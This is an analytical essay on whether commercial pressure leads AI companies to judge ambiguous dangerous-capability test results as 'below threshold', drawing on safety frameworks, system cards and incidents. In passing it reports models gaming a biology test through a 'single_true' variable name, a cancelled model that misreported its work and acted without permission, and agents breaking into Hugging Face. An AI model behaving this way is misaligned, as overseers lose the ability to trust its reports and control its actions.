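# Motivated reasoning in AI capability judgments made under commercial pressure

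## What a capability call is and where judgment enters it

Before an AI company releases a new model, some of its staff decide whether the model has become capable enough to be dangerous. The test results are often ambiguous, and the company wants to release the model. Can a release date lead staff who mean to be honest to read such results as showing that the model falls below the threshold for danger and so needs no further precautions? This matters because the companies write the rules for these decisions, run most of the tests and announce the results themselves.

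The rules are in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says that another 11 companies had adopted similar policies by March 2026.

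A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a safety framework requires more safeguards or a halt. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose shortage is now the main obstacle to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified adequate ones. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026. Anthropic's thresholds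 have carried lighter consequences since February 2026, when the company dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, though Williams and Freund point out that it kept the safeguards it already had.

A capability call is the decision that a model is above or below a capability threshold. The developer announces it in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and safety decisions. Anthropic's cards are more than 200 pages long, but much of the reasoning behind a call does not appear in them.

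### From the choice of tests to the signature

A capability call takes roughly six steps, and at each one somebody has discretion to choose among several defensible tests, criteria or readings of the evidence. Outsiders see only what the developer publishes. Internal files record some of the rest. Nobody recorded the remaining judgments at the time, so nobody can reconstruct them later, even with full access to the company.

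Staff begin by choosing tests. Anthropic's original policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold, reasoning that fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. Anthropic still offers no "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's framework doesn't describe its capability tests in detail either.

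Changing the tests can be sensible. For GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI retired two biology tests and added three new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that some versions of the model worked out that each question in one of the old tests had exactly one right answer, because a variable in the test software had "single_true" in its name. The card tells readers which tests the company ran and why it retired the two old ones, but system cards do not normally list the tests that staff considered and left out.

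The score then depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process known as elicitation. This requires good tools, a version of the model trained not to refuse, and a well-built scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model plan, run code and try again. OpenAI promises the best scaffolds available but still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is prudent, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one test. Scores also depend on how testers treat refusals. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.44% as run and 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Both figures clear the mark of 36.4%, but if the mark had been 55%, only the adjusted score would have cleared it.

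Discretion in elicitation is largely about when to stop. Anthropic's policy once set a figure of 1% of compute, but the company replaced it in 2024 with the aim of matching the effort it expects from adversaries. Cards usually describe the settings that testers used, but seldom how many approaches they tried or why they gave up on the last one. People tend to make the decision to stop without writing anything down.

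Somebody also has to decide what score would count as alarming. OpenAI calls such scores "indicative thresholds", and its framework has staff set them in advance. For its three newest tests of Critical biological capability, the company drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged for each test that the threshold was difficult to set. The table lists those three tests and an older one on virus shells, with the best score from Astra or a variant trained not to refuse.

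| What the model had to predict | Pass mark | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well altered virus shells package (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses and plasmids evolve together (error, so lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

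Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. A threshold of 0.5 on the virus-shell test would have reversed that result, though not necessarily the capability call. OpenAI reports the thresholds and the number of experts, but not the spread of the experts' answers or when it set each threshold. The date matters because a threshold constrains staff only if they set it before seeing any scores.

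Results seldom all agree, and OpenAI leaves the verdict to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In Astra's security tests, that included finding a reason to discount one high score and correcting a fault that limited others. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI cautioned that the score may be inflated, because in one task the model failed with the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding such flaws, OpenAI decided that the public grading program could not reliably trace flaws to their causes, which capped the results, so it built a better grader.

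A developer that made only the first sort of check would be practising selective follow-up, which means rechecking results that point one way while accepting those that point the other. Each recheck might be justified, and the set as a whole would still be biased in one direction. System cards report many of the rechecks that staff made, but there is no such record when everyone found a result plausible and nobody rechecked it.

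Even when the facts are agreed, someone has to decide what the threshold's words mean. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity covers attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no number attached to "many". At Anthropic, interpretation is formally the job of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it settled a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI progress holds a steady pace but would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend may well stay steady and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This interpretation is public because it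 appears in the policy's changelog, but a remark in a meeting that some result "isn't really what we meant" would never be recorded there.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, someone responsible for the business then takes part in the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the test report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. That person can decide without the group, but the board of directors can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. For Claude Opus 4.6, they had a report from the testing teams and a critique of it from a separate internal team.

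Sign-off is also the step with the best records. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees unredacted copies of its periodic Risk Reports, which set out its overall assessment of its models. Some of what the public cannot see is therefore written down. But the people who sign off start from a finished report, and others have already exercised most of the discretion described above in producing it.

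### Why opinion has gained weight over scores

Many capability tests are meant to support a rule-out, which is an argument that a model is below a threshold, not just a failure to show that it is above. Evaluators choose a task easier than the threshold, so that any model above the threshold would be sure to pass. A model that fails despite proper elicitation must therefore be below the threshold. A pass shows very little, because a model below the threshold could also pass. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three cybersecurity tests this way, saying that excelling on all of them was "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level.

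Models now score so high on many of these tasks that the tests can no longer show they are below a threshold. Such tests are called saturated. With Astra, OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests for this reason. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cybersecurity evaluations. It also reported that the model had roughly reached the scores that used to permit a straightforward rule-out on automated AI research, so the rule-out rested mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey.

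A developer in this position can build a harder test, for which experts have to estimate a new pass mark, or it can ask the experts directly. Either way, it relies on expert opinion where it once relied on a low score. Saturation can also give a developer reason to discount a high score. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, a variant without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive in the model's *System Card* (2026), because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are fair, but they also show that when a test is saturated, it is left to the developer to decide how much a high score means.

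Opinion does not always favour release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, cited test results and expert assessments in announcing that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Between those dates, Critical capability was neither ruled out nor confirmed, and discretion matters most in that situation. OpenAI responded to its doubts by tightening safeguards at once. Anthropic, on different evidence, judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the higher of its two biological thresholds and added that it held the judgment "with some uncertainty".

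### Bias, lying, error and accepted risk

Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting a particular conclusion affects how someone seeks, weighs or interprets evidence, often without them noticing. It is easy to confuse with other causes of a bad release. For example, an evaluator's model might score just below the threshold on a weapons test, with one run in ten going far better than the rest. She writes "below threshold", but the model's actual capability is above it.

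If she believed it was above when she wrote that, she lied. If she believed what she wrote and would have written the same with no launch planned, she made an honest error, perhaps because the test missed something. If she believed what she wrote but would have read the same numbers differently had the launch depended on the opposite answer, her reasoning was motivated. In that case, she looked for a fault in the one good run and found one, but didn't think to check the other nine.

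Knowingly accepting a risk is a different act. The evaluator reports that the model may well be above the threshold, and her company releases it anyway because it thinks the safeguards are sufficient or the benefits outweigh the risk. Both frameworks allow this. OpenAI lets its leadership accept "residual risks", and Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified. Such a decision may be reckless even if the capability call is accurate. In practice the two can be hard to separate, because a company that has already decided to take a risk may find it more comfortable to believe that the risk is small.

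The definition depends on what the evaluator would have concluded under other incentives, and no document can settle that for a single call. A lie may be exposed by a private message that contradicts the public statement, and a company that openly accepts a risk has said so. Motivated reasoning shows up at most as a pattern across many calls, and that pattern is hard to interpret. Elicitation gives only a lower bound on ability, so honest errors should also tend toward "below threshold". A habit of precaution shifts calls in the other direction and could hide a real bias.

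### Three points of disagreement

Whether commercial pressure distorts capability calls depends on three further questions, and the opposing views part on each of them.

- Are sincere experts biased in this way? Psychologists have looked for the effect in experiments, but their subjects were not specialists applying written criteria to a model they had spent weeks testing.
- Does the pressure reach the people who judge? A tester who has no stake in the launch date has little to be motivated by, and a chief executive has a great deal. Much depends on whether a call is really made at the signature or in the earlier choices of tests, effort and pass marks.
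- Have the calls in fact been wrong in one direction? Answering this takes later evidence of what the models could do, and some way of telling bias from tests that simply measure too low.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can believe that experts are biased and that commercial pressure affects them, and still think the capability calls are sound because developers have built in enough caution to compensate.

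## The case that commercial pressure biases calls toward "below threshold"

Holden Karnofsky has described this pressure from inside Anthropic. He helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, joined the company full-time in January 2025, and led the rewriting of its policy. He posted a personal account of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, when Anthropic published the new version in February 2026. He wrote that staff knew that if they declared a model to be above either of two capability thresholds, the old policy would require Anthropic to pause or slow down even if no other company did, which could be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked these capabilities and that the company's safeguards were on track. He also wrote that he didn't think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls.

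One of the two thresholds covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, and the other covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, required a model above the AI-progress threshold to have at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. Anthropic expected to require the same for the weapons threshold. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something almost as drastic.

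Anthropic's rule was also to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it, so doubt alone could have led to a pause. The rule was cautious, but much depended on whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accepted the case that a model was below the threshold.

One reader of Karnofsky's post objected that staff had been under pressure to misrepresent the risk, and that this cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressures, not pressures imposed by executives, and compared them to people's ordinary reluctance to admit they were wrong. If he is right, managers did not pressure the testers, but motivated reasoning can occur without such pressure.

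His testimony has limits. It comes from one person at one company, and he offered it in support of a policy change he had wanted for a year, which gave him a reason to dwell on the old policy's faults. His assurance about the calls is also hard to weigh, because people whose reasoning is motivated often don't notice it. Calls can also be biased without any one of them being unreasonable, if the evidence allows several reasonable answers and the company keeps arriving at the convenient one.

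Williams and Freund list the same problem among Anthropic's justifications for the new policy. The company had a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They describe another perverse incentive in the old policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A company relying on that clause would have reason to argue that its model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot.

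The incentive to call a model "below threshold" is only as strong as people's belief that an "above" call would bring the promised penalty. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, and if everyone at the company had agreed, an "above" call would have seemed less damaging. Karnofsky's account suggests that many people took the commitment seriously. The more a company promises to do above a threshold, the more it stands to gain from concluding that its model is below, which is a problem for anyone who writes a safety framework. Anthropic responded by dropping its promise to pause.

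### Who pays for each kind of mistake

An "above" call commits a company to a lot of extra work even when nobody expects a pause. For the level of security below the one that worried Karnofsky, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees working on security and related tasks. To stop its models from helping with biological weapons, it also had to build classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, into its production systems. According to Karnofsky, staff then had to keep updating those systems as the classifiers changed, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decide which customers to exempt. These burdens follow soon after the call, and everyone involved can see that the call caused them.

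A wrong "below threshold" call mostly harms people outside the company, and only if somebody obtains the model, tries to misuse it and succeeds, which could take years or never happen. If a terrorist group made a pathogen with a model's help, investigators might never learn which model it had used, or even that it had used one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties. The report is discussing spending on safety, not the reading of test results, but a capability call often decides whether a company has to spend that money, so the same incentive plausibly applies.

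Staff also hear complaints from customers when they are too cautious, but usually hear nothing when they are not cautious enough, because most of the time nobody will have caused a disaster with the model. Over several releases, honest people could come to believe that their tests are too strict, when they have only learned that strictness produces complaints.

An "above" call may also seem to do little good. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced its new policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it had no strong argument that the risk was low, or that it was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky expected this ambiguity to last a long time. He feared that if Anthropic paused during it, outsiders would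 think the company was raising a false alarm and competitors would carry on.

This gives people who care little about money a reason to hope for a "below threshold" call. Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic to make AI safer and believes the world is better off with Anthropic among the leading developers. She may dread a pointless pause as much as the sales team does. Commercial pressure can therefore influence her through her ideals, and she may find this conflict of interest harder to recognise than one involving her shares.

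Competition discourages an "above" call, because a company that stops to build safeguards loses ground to those that don't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. On this view, even a company founded for safety has to behave much like any other to stay at the frontier.

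*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several models of AI competition, including one from 2016 in which Armstrong and colleagues show that the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and holding back is harder if they can hide their capabilities from each other. These economic models explain why a company might knowingly choose speed over safety, but they don't show that wanting to move fast changes how its staff interpret test results.

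In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, one anonymous participant expected competition to push firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were probable. Such a firm would be knowingly accepting a risk. Commercial pressure would bias the capability call itself only if it kept the firm from reaching that understanding.

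Companies also have reasons to be strict. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models or safeguards as a benchmark. They suggest that companies may fear falling behind competitors because safeguards can be costly and slow to build. But they also note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for regulation and protect it after an accident. According to a comment in the expert study, developers will also want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash that would follow.

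A wrong "below" call can hurt the developer in these ways, which weakens the argument from unequal consequences. The argument loses less force when a mistake would be hard to trace, or when customers can't tell a careful call from a convenient one. The balance probably varies by company and by kind of danger. A cyberattack that investigators could trace to a particular model within days should worry the model's developer more than a biological risk that might take years to appear.

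### How honest readings can produce a biased result

Suppose a model sits exactly at a threshold, so that each defensible reading of the evidence has an even chance of placing it "below". An evaluator can choose from three such readings, which might differ in their tests, pass marks or interpretations of the threshold's wording. If she picks one before seeing the results, she will call the model "below" half the time.

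Now suppose that each time a reading comes out "above", she thinks of a sound reason to prefer another, and she stops as soon as one comes out "below". She will call the model "above" only if all three readings come out that way, which has a ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, chance of happening. In the other 87.5% of cases she calls it "below", using a reading she can defend and sincerely believes.

The calculation assumes that the readings are independent, that each is equally defensible, and that she always takes a favourable one if there is one. The table gives the results for other numbers of readings. Its last column is for a model somewhat above the threshold, for which a single reading would come out "below" only 30% of the time.

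| Readings to choose from | Chance of "below" for a model at the threshold | Chance of "below" for a model somewhat above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 75% | 51% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 83.2% |

The last column is more worrying. The evaluator would miss this model 30% of the time with one reading fixed in advance, but almost two-thirds of the time if she could choose among three.

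In practice, readings are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller. A raw score and a score adjusted for refusals come from the same runs, so they often fall on the same side of the pass mark. If all three readings always agreed, having a choice would make no difference, and the model at the threshold would come out "below" 50% of the time. If they were forced to agree in half of all cases and were independent in the rest, the figure would be 68.75%. Ten ways of analysing one test may therefore offer little real choice, though an evaluator who can also change the test or reinterpret the threshold has much more.

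Selective follow-up can produce a similar bias even if no one compares several readings. Suppose a team makes 100 calls on models at the threshold, and half of the first readings come out "above". The team rechecks only those 50, perhaps because they would delay a launch, and overturns 40% of them. This moves 20 calls to "below", raising the number of "below" calls from 50 to 70.

This assumes that the team never rechecks a "below" result and that its second answer is final. If it rechecked both kinds and overturned 40% of each, 20 calls would move in each direction and the "below" total would stay at 50. When the team rechecks only "above" results, the total also depends on how correlated the recheck is with the first reading. For a model at the threshold, an independent recheck would overturn half of the "above" results and bring the total to 75, so the 40% figure already assumes a slight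 correlation. If the team reused most of its data and assumptions and overturned only 10%, the total would be 55.

Rechecking only the "above threshold" results can bias a team's calls toward "below", even if every recheck is correct. Suppose a team tests 100 models, of which 50 are truly above the threshold and 50 truly below, and the first reading is wrong for 20% of each group. The team then has 10 false alarms and 10 dangerous models wrongly called "below". If it rechecks every "above" result without making a mistake, it corrects the 10 false alarms but leaves the 10 dangerous models where they were. The team is now right about 90 models instead of 80, but all of its remaining errors favour release.

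All of these numbers are invented. To measure the effect in a real company, someone would have to count the readings staff tried and the rechecks they made in each direction. The examples also assume that evaluators lean toward the convenient answer, but having an incentive to do so doesn't prove that they do. Some may respond to the pressure by checking favourable results more carefully. A company can also set its pass marks low enough to allow for a moderate bias.

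### Why missing records matter

A reader can't judge how much to trust an evaluator's conclusion without knowing how many readings she tried. Suppose a single reading comes out "below" for 80% of the models that are below a threshold and for 20% of those above it. A reader who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and sees one reading, chosen in advance, come out "below", should be 80% confident that the model is below the threshold.

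If the evaluator instead took the most favourable of three independent readings, she would get "below" for 99% of the models that are below the threshold and 49% of those that are above it. A reader who sees "below" should then be only 67% confident that it is correct. But if the evaluator reports only the reading she settled on, the published text could be the same as if she had taken a single reading, and the reader would not know to be less confident.

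Companies often publish little of their reasoning, even for the results they do report. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies usually don't explain why they treat results as evidence of safety when those results often seem strong, especially for biological and cyber threats. It adds that they don't share enough for outsiders to tell how badly the tests underestimate the models. If a company doesn't explain why it accepted one interpretation, outsiders probably can't work out which others it rejected.

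Occasionally a company publicly interprets its own safety rule in a way that suits it. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, which tracks violations of AI companies' safety policies, reports that xAI's framework prohibited deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

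Another of her examples is Google, which had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

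Gallagher thinks such outcomes are predictable, even without negligence, when companies write their own rules and then judge their own performance. The xAI and Google examples support part of the case, because the companies interpreted safety rules in ways that allowed a release. But the examples concern whether a rule applied, not whether a model had a dangerous capability. They also come from an organisation that looks for violations, so they don't show how often companies interpret their rules strictly.

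Outsiders could dispute these decisions because the rules and scores were public. They cannot do that when an evaluator interprets the results one way, finds the model above the threshold, and tries another interpretation without recording the first. Without those records, critics also cannot use a published report to show that a team discarded earlier results, because a team that ran only one analysis and found the model below the threshold may publish the same report as a team that got that result on its third attempt.

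## The case that the calls are sound or err toward caution

Ambiguous evidence gives an evaluator room to pick a convenient answer, but it can also force an honest evaluator to guess. Defenders of the companies' calls start by assuming the evaluator is honest. They add that companies have several times declared a model dangerous to their own disadvantage, and that an AI company can have reasons to make its models sound more dangerous than they are.

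### Guessing in the grey zone

The "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described in biology is an example of what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", where a company can't make a convincing case either that a model's risk is low or that it is high. He worked on the original proposal for safety frameworks with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The proposal was based on the assumption that a company that continued past the danger point could tell its staff, its board and the authorities that the risk was immediate. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect capability tests to reveal so much, and to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models.

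The grey zone exists partly because developers use tests that are easier than the threshold. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is above a threshold. She runs a test that 95% of models above the threshold would pass, along with half of those below it. If the model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold drops to about 2%, which is low enough to be a good basis for ruling that out. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 32%. She can then no longer show that the risk is low, but "below" is still the more likely answer and would be correct about two times in three.

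The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a "below" call can be a fair best guess even after a worrying result. The safety framework determines whether a best guess is enough. Anthropic's old policy put the burden of proof on a "below" call, so an evaluator who put the chance at 32% would apply the stricter safeguards while believing the model probably didn't need them. Anthropic says it did this when a model approached a threshold and the tests were inconclusive.

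Whether a safeguard is justified also depends on how disruptive it is. A 32% chance of serious danger justifies one that causes little disruption. If the only safeguard is a pause of several years while competitors carry on, a reasonable person could decide against it. Karnofsky similarly argues that companies should aim for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He thinks that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will comply with its wording but ignore its purpose.

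But the cost of an "above" call should affect only what the company does about the 32%, not the estimate itself. The grey zone therefore explains why an individual "below" call can be honest, but not why calls should become more favourable as "above" calls cost more.

Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with both sound and motivated judgment. It took precautions at the lower level, where it could do so "at reasonable costs", but dropped its promise to pause before it reached the higher levels. The company says it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. A company that was fooling itself could have kept the promise and continued to find its models below the threshold. But because Anthropic dropped the promise, nobody will learn whether it would have judged a model to be above the threshold if that had required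 a pause.

### When companies acted as if a model was dangerous

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These safeguards are meant to stop the model from helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons, and to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing it. Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined that the model needed them. According to Karnofsky, the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post written just before the launch, cites a TIME article reporting that safety evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic released a companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower standard, so it distinguished between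 the two models.

If Anthropic was wrong in this call, it erred toward caution. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had reserved the right to remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but in February 2026 it reported that it had kept improving them.

The call was less disruptive to the business than it might have been because Anthropic had prepared for it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require the safeguards. By the time of the call, Anthropic had more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model. It expected the programs that screen conversations to add only moderate computing costs.

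Anthropic also had some control over what an "above" call would require, which makes such a call easier to make. The security standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to stop, and Anthropic widened that exclusion in the first revision after March 2025. Karnofsky recalls that some staff thought the standard had to prevent theft even by technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he believes the company would probably have met that lower standard without the limits on outgoing data.

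OpenAI made a similar decision in 2025. In June, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for users, and treated it as High. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. In December, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reported that the company was now assuming that new models could reach that level. This default leaves less room for motivated reasoning, because staff no longer have to win an argument before the safeguards apply.

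The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity is a stronger example, because it was the first time OpenAI had used its highest level. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, 2026, it had strong evidence. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was in doubt, so the company had built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that version, Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by a wide margin and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, which is meant to keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

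A "below" call would have been hard to defend with results like these, so the September decision is little evidence of how OpenAI handles doubtful cases. OpenAI's August 7 warning that it could not rule out Critical capability is stronger evidence. OpenAI had only preliminary results then and could have waited for better ones, but it issued the warning publicly and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

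OpenAI slowed its model development even though its main rival, Anthropic, did not, which is evidence against the view that competition makes such a slowdown impossible. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring took roughly an extra 20% of the computing power spent on running the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

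But the capability call caused only part of that cost. OpenAI says the two-week pause followed the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that it used the time to secure its training systems. The break-in did not involve Astra. The August 7 call added continuous monitoring whenever Astra used tools and the strictest security rules for work on the model. The announcement also came amid security incidents at several AI companies and efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). After a public failure, a company may lose more by seeming careless than by delaying a product, so OpenAI's caution in August is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a year without such incidents or political attention.

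The delay was also short. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model launched on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning and two days after the Critical rating. A limited group of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The rating therefore led to weeks of work and some lost sales, but OpenAI still released the model.

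Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) in the Wall Street Journal. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, notes that the confirmation came at an awkward time, one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

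OpenAI cancelled the release over alignment, meaning whether a model does what people want, rather than over a capability judgment that a dangerous ability had crossed a threshold. Still, the decision shows that researchers at OpenAI could raise concerns in internal testing and stop a launch that was days or weeks away.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence about capability calls, because the commercial incentives differ. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a business reason to hold the model back as well as a safety reason. But a model that could help design a pathogen might still be an excellent product for nearly everyone who pays for it. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it had another product to sell.

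These decisions show that commercial pressure doesn't always determine the outcome, but not that it has no effect. A company could have made the same announcements if it had declared models "above" the threshold when the evidence was overwhelming or the safeguards were affordable, and "below" in every other doubtful case. Checking for this would require examining the doubtful cases that were judged "below", which companies rarely publicize.

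### The charge that companies exaggerate danger

Some critics think that companies are biased in the opposite direction. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 as unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from the general public but offered it to a group of partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "clearly incredible marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. *Against credulous AI hype* argues more generally that the documents released with a new model are mainly advertising for customers and investors.

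Other critics attacked the evidence. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, pointed out that the testers had turned sandboxing off, which made the task much easier than a real attack. He also said that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reported that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called the affair "BS from self-delusion" in response to similar claims by Aisle, an AI security company.

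Altman accuses Anthropic of using a sales technique, which does not require Anthropic to believe anything false. LeCun's accusation is much closer to motivated reasoning, because he describes people who have convinced themselves of something.

Altman's comparison doesn't quite fit the facts. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic gave its partners $100 million in credits to use Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source security, so the partners received the $100 million rather than paid it, though free credits are also a good way to win customers. Altman was talking about a competitor, but four months later his own company issued a warning about Astra and restricted its strongest cybersecurity functions. People outside Anthropic also took Mythos seriously. Fortune reported in April that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning,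 thought its abilities called for urgent international cooperation.

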